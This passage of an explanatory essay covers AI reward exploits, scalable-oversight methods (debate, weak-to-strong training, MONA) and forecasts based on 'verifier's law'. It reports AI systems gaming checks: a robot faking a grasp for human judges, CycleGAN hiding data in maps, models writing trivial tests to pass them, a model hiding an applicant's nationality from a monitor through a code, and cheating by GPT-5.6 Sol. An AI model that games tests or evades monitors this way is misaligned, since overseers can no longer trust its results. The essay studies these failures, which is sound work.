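| Arrange seven endless cylinders so that each touches all the others | Make cylinders nearly parallel, which exploits rounding errors | Require every contact to lie inside a fixed cube |
| Find a convex polygon in which every corner has four others at equal distances | Move corners very close together or very far apart | Divide the error by the square of the shortest side |
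| Guess a hidden function by questioning a language model that knows it | Trick the model into stating the function | Treat any answer other than "yes" or "no" as "yes" |

These remedies change the score the search is optimising, so the search may find another weakness. A separate check afterwards gives better evidence. One of the problems is to find the largest object that can pass through a corridor with two turns in different planes, a three-dimensional version of moving a sofa round a corner. The best earlier design has an estimated volume of 1.770, and the researchers estimate AlphaEvolve's at 1.84. They then moved the object along its path in very small steps and counted only the parts they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. This guarantees a volume of at least 1.81, so more than half of the apparent gain remains.

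Testing on new inputs can also catch a false solution, but only if the inputs differ in the right way. One problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is to cover a square grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible while leaving one uncovered square in each row and column. Georgiev and colleagues asked for a method that works for every grid size, but scored it only on sizes that are perfect squares, such as 16, 25 and 36. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for those sizes, but its results on other sizes were inconsistent, which testing on more perfect squares would not have revealed.

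The most thorough checking was for Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. The goal is to find ones with as few points as possible. AlphaEvolve proposed constructions in a finite version of three-dimensional space. Deep Think, a Google reasoning model, derived formulas for their sizes, which the researchers compared with actual counts. In one case AlphaProof also turned Deep Think's argument into a Lean proof. In four dimensions, there was no exact formula to compare with the counts, and the proof involved much harder mathematics that AlphaProof couldn't handle, so the researchers had to check it by hand.

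### When a person is the check

Human judges can be fooled. In a 2017 experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind researchers, people compared pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and chose the one in which the robot seemed closer to its goal. The robot learned from a reward model trained on those choices. In one task, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

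The judges saw the scene from one angle and couldn't tell how far away the claw was. Adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge solved this. A force sensor in the claw would also have shown that it was holding nothing, however convincing the picture looked.

Inspecting a solution more carefully doesn't always reveal an exploit. Dharna and colleagues describe CycleGAN, a program that learned to turn aerial photographs into maps and then turn the maps back into the original photographs. A map leaves out most of the detail in a photograph, so exact reconstruction should have been impossible. Casey Chu and colleagues found in 2017 that the program was hiding the missing detail in the map as a faint pattern that people can't see. In one case, black dots on a white roof reappeared in the reconstructed photograph although that part of the map looked plain grey. The maps looked right, and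 the only visible sign of the exploit was that the reconstruction was suspiciously good.

People also make the opposite mistake and take a discovery for an error, as some observers did with Move 37.

### Giving the judge some help

In debate, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Suppose one system states a total for 1,048,576 numbers, and the judge has time to look up only one of them. The system must give a subtotal for each half of the list. Its opponent picks the half whose subtotal it disputes, the system splits that half again, and so on. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge looks up. If the original total was false, at least one subtotal must be false in every round, so an honest opponent can always lead the judge to an error.

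Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The judges answered questions about stories that they couldn't read, while the debaters could read and quote them. Language model judges were right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent without help, and human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent. But the right answer was already in the story, and the judges could rely on the quotations because a program checked them. A debate about a new scientific idea has no such text to quote.

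A long argument may also contain a flaw that neither side can find, so the honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to point to the faulty step. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras offer a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). They prove that, under their rules, an honest debater can win with about as much computing as its opponent. The proof assumes that the argument is stable, which roughly means that its conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in how likely each step is to be true.

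*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Joshua Engels and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often oversight succeeds as the gap in ability grows. It treats oversight as a game and gives each side a rating, as in chess. In chess, a gap of 400 rating points would give the stronger player about 91 per cent of the available score. At that gap, the estimated success rate of oversight is 51.7 per cent for debate and 10.0 per cent when the overseer has to find a weakness deliberately hidden in computer code. These estimates already include the use of models of intermediate ability to help with the oversight, and they fall further as the stronger system improves.

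Weak-to-strong training relies on the learner to correct some of its supervisor's mistakes. A weak model labels examples, and a stronger model trains on the labels. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, who introduced the method in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), measured success as

$$\frac{\text{student's score}-\text{supervisor's score}}{\text{score of a student trained on correct labels}-\text{supervisor's score}}.$$

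If the supervisor scores 60, the student 80 and a student trained on correct labels 90, training on the supervisor's labels has recovered two thirds of the gap. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5. This version of the training favored GPT-4's own confident answers when they conflicted with the supervisor's labels.

GPT-4 had probably already learned much about these tasks from human text, so the weak labels only needed to bring that knowledge out. Nobody has such knowledge of an undiscovered solution. The method also works best when the supervisor's mistakes are hard to predict. If the supervisor consistently mistakes a claw in front of an object for a grasp, a capable student can learn the same mistake.

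### Approving each step in advance

Some exploits take several steps, and no single step earns much without the others. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to prevent these even when the overseer couldn't recognise the exploit. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action partly for what it leads to later. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains the agent to choose the action $a$ in state $s$ that maximises only

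$$r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a),$$

where $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns only those whose steps look promising to the overseer.

In one experiment, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. It earns a reward if the tests are correct, but nobody checks whether they are thorough. The next table uses invented rewards to show how the two methods differ.

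| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct tests | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Later reward for passing them | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Overseer's approval of the tests | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| What ordinary training compares | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| What MONA compares when the model writes the tests | 1.8 | 1.1 |

With ordinary training, the real model learned to write correct tests that all expected the same output, which made them easy to pass. It earned a high reward but did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower reward but did much better on those tests. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times.

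In a second test, a model rewrote a loan application and then decided on it, while a monitor looked for references to the applicant's nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to pass the nationality on through a hidden code in the rewrite. In a third test, a simple simulated agent learned to block the camera that recorded its score so that it could score twice. MONA prevented both exploits. It also worked fairly well when the overseer's judgements were noisy, but multi-step exploits could return if those judgements depended on observed results.

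MONA can't prevent an exploit that succeeds in one step, such as telling a user what they want to hear. The agent can still persuade the overseer that a bad action is good. MONA also wouldn't have protected the tokamak unless the person approving each action knew what those coils did to the machine.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA may also reduce performance, because an agent won't learn an excellent strategy whose value its overseer can't see. Their example is Move 37. The exact rules of Go made it safe to reward a strategy that nobody understood, but when a reward may be wrong, such a strategy could be either a discovery or an exploit. They present MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for today's, whose exploits do limited damage.

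### How much should people have to understand?

The more an overseer has to understand before approving a result, the fewer exploits get through, but the fewer discoveries do too. As an invented example, suppose a search produces 1,000 surprising, high-scoring results, of which 50 are discoveries and the rest are exploits. A check passes 90 per cent of the discoveries and 10 per cent of the exploits. A stricter overseer, who approves only what they fully understand, passes 20 per cent of the discoveries and, by mistake, one exploit in a thousand.

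| Rule | Discoveries accepted | Exploits accepted | Share that are discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every high score | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| One check | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Two independent checks | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |
| Full understanding | 10 | 0.95 | 91% |

The best rule depends on how much harm an exploit does. A false record in circle packing only needs correcting, but a bad strategy in a reactor could destroy the reactor. If each exploit does as much harm as a discovery does good, requiring two checks gives a net benefit of 31, and requiring full understanding gives only about 9. If each exploit does ten times as much harm, two checks give a net loss of 54.5, and full understanding just about breaks even. The second check has to be independent, because two judges looking through the same camera would make the same mistake about the claw.

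Researchers disagree about how far to restrict open-ended systems. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman describe a tension between control and creativity. People want an open-ended search because it finds things they didn't foresee, but that also means they can't be sure it will stay safe. Ivaxi Sheth and colleagues put more weight on the danger in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025), arguing that a system that keeps changing and building on its own results is hard to predict, control and keep aligned with what people want.

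Dharna and colleagues, who include Clune and Lehman, also warn that holding a system strictly to a fixed objective, even a carefully chosen one, may prevent the exploration that leads to unexpected discoveries. But they expect systems to keep finding ways around whatever checks people use, including automated ones.

Hughes and colleagues think a system worth building must keep its results understandable to people. They also argue for putting human observers first where safety is concerned, because a superhuman system could remember more than people can and so might keep learning from its own results long after people have stopped being able to.

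Requiring people to understand every result would be too strict in mathematics, where they can rely on a Lean proof that nobody has followed in full, provided that it proves the statement they meant. Understanding matters more when the verifier checks only part of what people want, as in the tokamak. Even then, people can learn from a result after the system has found it, as Krenn did from his program and grandmasters did from AlphaZero's chess. Silver says that Move 37 is now part of what Go players know, so an overseer today might well approve it in advance. But AlphaGo had to play it first, without anyone's approval, when a mistake could only have lost it a game.

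## Which superhuman abilities should be expected first, and how soon?

AlphaGo could learn moves like Move 37 because millions of games could be scored by the rules of Go with very little computation, and losing one did no harm. If a system has to explore to surpass people, and needs a verifier to identify which attempts worked, then superhuman ability should come first where checking is fast, takes few resources and is hard to game. It should come later in fields like medicine, where checking is slower and failed attempts can harm patients, even on problems that people find no harder than a research-level proof.

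### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei called this prediction "verifier's law" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). According to the law, the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei counts a task as easy to verify if it meets the five conditions in this table. The table's verdicts on the four examples follow from earlier sections.

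| Task | Objective answer | Checked in seconds | Many checks at once | Low noise | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing circles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proving a statement in Lean | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finding a drug | Yes | No | Few | No | Yes |
| Answering an open research question | Often disputed | No | Few | No | Roughly |

Lean only accepts or rejects a proof, and a game of Go ends in a win or a loss, so a graded score evidently isn't essential. Easy checking isn't enough, since the two prime factors of a well-chosen 600-digit number are easy to check by multiplying them, but nobody knows a practical way to find them. In a post that Simon Willison (2025) quotes, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes the requirement as practice, meaning that a system must be able to start again, make many attempts efficiently and get a reward for good ones.

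A little arithmetic combines these points. If an attempt costs $a$, a check costs $v$ and each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, one success costs on average

$$\frac{a+v}{p}.$$

If an attempt costs \$1 and succeeds one time in 1,000, each success costs an average of \$1,010 when checking an attempt costs one cent, and about \$10 million when it takes a \$10,000 laboratory test. A better model that succeeds one time in ten would reduce the cost with laboratory tests to about \$100,000. Human scientists also manage with expensive checks by making good guesses. So verifier's law predicts the order in which fields will progress for a given level of guessing, but better guessing could bring earlier progress in fields where checks are expensive.

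The record so far fits the law. Cao and Yang observe that AI discovery has advanced fastest in programming, mathematics, algorithm design and sciences that rely on simulation, and the open problems that AI systems solved in 2026 were mostly mathematical. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because developers chose to train most heavily on subjects where they could check answers automatically, and progress in those subjects is also the easiest to notice.

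### Two unpublished research questions

AI research allows a fairer comparison, because only some of its problems have an automatic score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite several scored tasks on which agents have beaten human experts, such as improving the training of a small language model. They then gave agents two questions without such a score, each from a paper that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but was not yet public. One was about how a language model's personas are structured and how far people can control them. The other asked for a way to detect when a model's input data no longer resemble its training data.

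Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, \$3,000 of model use, graphics chips for experiments and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would. They gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although 9 of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand expected them to get stuck in errors. The agents were much worse at deciding what to do. The agent working on changed data considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that the detector it was trying to build could not exist, a conclusion one reviewer called "a huge leap".

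Verifier's law would predict this split, since an agent can check whether code runs but has no comparable test for whether it has given up on an idea too soon. The agents did receive criticism, however, from a separate copy of the model that reviewed their drafts. It never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

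Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at doing it. If so, developers could use a model's judgement as a reward and make quick progress. The experiment can't settle this because both papers were bad, so a critic that rejects everything would have been right both times.

The failures could also have causes other than poor verification. The agents forgot instructions as the days passed and left more than half of their model budget unspent. When the team repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in similar ways, though it used up its budget in just over two days. Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers had already answered them in their own way and knew that an AI system had written the papers. Several project leaders also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Developers have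 since released stronger models, and the team plans to test some of them.

In a talk reported in Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026), Roberta Raileanu, who leads the open-endedness team at Google DeepMind, said that agents improve quickly on open research problems and then stall, while human experts keep improving. She thinks the search methods are good enough but that agents lack a reward for things like novelty or a promising dead end. Her team has built a program that can generate more than 400 million AI research tasks, and early results suggest that training on a wider variety of them helps agents with unfamiliar tasks.

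### How much an attempt teaches

Exploration costs something even when checking is free, because most failures teach very little. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, its pass-or-fail result carries on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information.

| Chance of success | Bits per attempt | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 10 |
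| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | 1,000,000 |

At 1 in 100, the rare success carries 6.6 bits and each failure only 0.014, since the failure was almost certain anyway.

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares this with training on text. Each token of text can teach a model up to 16 bits early in training and about 3 bits later, when the model can already predict most of the text. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens before it gets a single mark, so it learns at most 0.0001 bits per token. On the longest tasks, which may take a million tokens, the limit is a hundred times lower. Ord estimates that the shift to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

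Ord suspects that systems trained by reinforcement learning will lack breadth. Text covers thousands of subjects that no developer had in mind, whereas reinforcement learning makes a system very good at the tasks it practises. DeepMind found that training its Atari agent on one game usually made it harder for the agent to learn another. If he is right, superhuman abilities will arrive one field at a time, in whatever order developers train for them.

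A recent experiment partly supports him. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other subjects one model improved while the other got worse.

Ord anticipates some of the replies to the argument about information. Partial credit can carry more than one bit, though he doubts that a model could use more than a few. Shorter tasks give more marks per token, but a model that already passes nearly all of them learns little from each. Bits also differ in value, because the result of a task always matters to that task, while the exact wording of a hasty website comment hardly matters.

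Better starting models also help. Raising the chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 gives about 40 times as much information per attempt. The results of AlphaGo Zero's first 4.9 million games carried at most 4.9 million bits, or about 600 kilobytes, yet that was enough for it to beat the program that had defeated Lee Sedol. Its search got much more out of those results by working out the consequences of each move exactly, which is harder to do for a research plan.

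### Does more training keep helping?

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord uses two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, to estimate how scores rise with computing. A hundredfold increase in the computing used for reinforcement learning raised o1's score on a school mathematics competition from about 33 to 66 per cent. Giving the model a hundred times as much computing while it answered raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent. At those rates, reinforcement learning would need a 10,000-fold increase in computing to match the second gain.

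Early increases in spending on reinforcement learning were affordable because it was a tiny part of the total training cost. Once it costs as much as training on text, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought in October 2025 that one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 might be the last cheap one.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the charts have few points and no numbers on the computing axis, and that a better algorithm can more than double the slope. It also estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold each year. AI systems have since solved open mathematical problems, so Ord's slowdown has not shown up in mathematics. Outsiders can't tell how much of this progress came from additional reinforcement learning.

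Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured such curves directly for RLVR. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for up to 100,000 hours of graphics-chip time and tested it on similar problems held back from training. Its success rate $R$ followed

$$R=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $C$ is the computing used, $R_0$ the starting rate, $A$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the amount of computing that gives half the possible gain, and $B$ the steepness. If $B=1$, ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$ gives 91 per cent of the possible gain and a hundred times gives 99 per cent. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the next 50,000.

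Performance under this kind of training levels off, but changes to the model or method can raise the ceiling. Correcting a small numerical mismatch in one version of the training raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. Letting the model write longer answers also raised it. A much larger model had a higher ceiling, and overtook the small one after a sixth of the reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues therefore measured the limit of a particular model and method on a fixed set of problems, which may not be the limit of exploration.

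Early results may not show whether a run is about to level off. Cheng and colleagues fitted two formulas to the first 200 steps of two runs: the curve above, and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. Both formulas fitted well. When training continued to step 350, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that also included programming levelled off. Predictions were less reliable for programming and planning tests than for mathematics.

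A success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it cannot follow a straight line indefinitely, but a rating has no upper limit. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) rated game-playing agents by comparing their scores on the same levels, treating each comparison as a match. In Craftax, every tenfold increase in computing added about 224 points, so an agent trained with ten times more computing would win about 78 per cent of matches. The trend predicted results with up to a hundred times more computing. But the best model size did not grow steadily as computing increased, and Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting such laws in every environment.

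RLVR tends to reduce variety, which is one likely reason performance levels off. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) links this loss of variety to such plateaus. Cheng and colleagues found that the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, although about one answer in eight used a strategy missing from the original model's 16 attempts. If loss of variety is the main cause, methods that preserve variety might raise the level at which performance plateaus.

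### Waiting for the laboratory

Real experiments also yield information slowly. A laboratory that runs 100 month-long experiments at once, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, gets at most 8 bits a month from their pass-or-fail results. Experiments usually yield more than that, since a failed drug trial still produces measurements of dose and side effects. But a system still has to wait for those measurements and be able to use them.

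Simulators can save much of the time spent waiting for real tests. Suppose one drug candidate in 10,000 works, and a simulator passes 90 per cent of those that work and 1 per cent of those that don't. From a million candidates it passes about 10,090, of which 90 work. The laboratory then needs about 112 real tests per success instead of 10,000.

This calculation assumes that the search doesn't learn to exploit the simulator's errors, which the agent trained in an imitation of Doom did. Simulators are most useful where people know the governing equations, as in Krenn's optics program. The network that controlled the Swiss fusion reactor also trained in a simulator before it ran the real coils, but physicists had to spot the risk to the machine.

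No simulator can predict nearly that accurately what a new drug will do throughout a human body. Superhuman results should therefore come earlier in optics or plasma control than in medicine. AI could speed up medical research considerably, but trials would still limit how fast it moves.

### Forecasts with dates

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI says it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says it already has an automated "research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. The next stage requires a system that can choose questions and recognise inadequate answers, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment failed to do. Meeting the target therefore seems to depend on either developers finding a way to reward good research judgement, or that judgement improving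 as models get better at tasks that can be marked automatically.

Open-ended research might also matter less than academics think. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on it and how much consists of improving results on well-defined measurements. If most of the work is improving those results, developers could automate a large part of it without building AI that can do open-ended research.

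A September 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers gives a similar date. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, the paper says that some tentative extrapolations point to the automation of months-long research projects by mid-2028. These extrapolations assume that progress on measurable tasks will carry over to projects whose results are hard to judge. The measurements are also getting less reliable, as METR's trouble with cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol shows.

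Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports median dates for artificial general intelligence of 2050 from experts and 2047 from people with strong forecasting records, assuming it arrives before 2100. Its definition requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

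These dates conflict less than they appear to. OpenAI's target covers one field, in which many results can be checked on a computer. The institute's definition requires AI to master every occupation, and by the reasoning behind verifier's law, the last one mastered will be one where recognising good work is slow or difficult. Someone could expect automated AI research in 2028 and general superhuman ability decades later without contradiction. The remaining disagreement is over whether automated researchers would quickly find ways to train systems for the hard-to-check fields. Ord's argument about breadth suggests they would have to work through those fields one by one.

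Some results would favour the faster forecasts:

- The authors of many unpublished papers, in several fields, accept what agents produce from the same questions.
- A system that sets its own problems keeps improving through a hundredfold increase in training, and does so on outside tests that also get harder.
- Training on mathematics and programming makes models reliably better at planning experiments that they have never practised.
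- AI systems repeatedly surpass the best experts in a field with no cheap verifier or accurate simulator.

The last of these would also count against verifier's law. The slower forecasts would gain support if agents kept setting records on scored tasks while experts kept rejecting their open-ended work, or if larger models and better training methods stopped raising the ceilings that Khatri and colleagues measured. A model that became superhuman only in the subjects it was trained on would support Ord's view, however many subjects there were.
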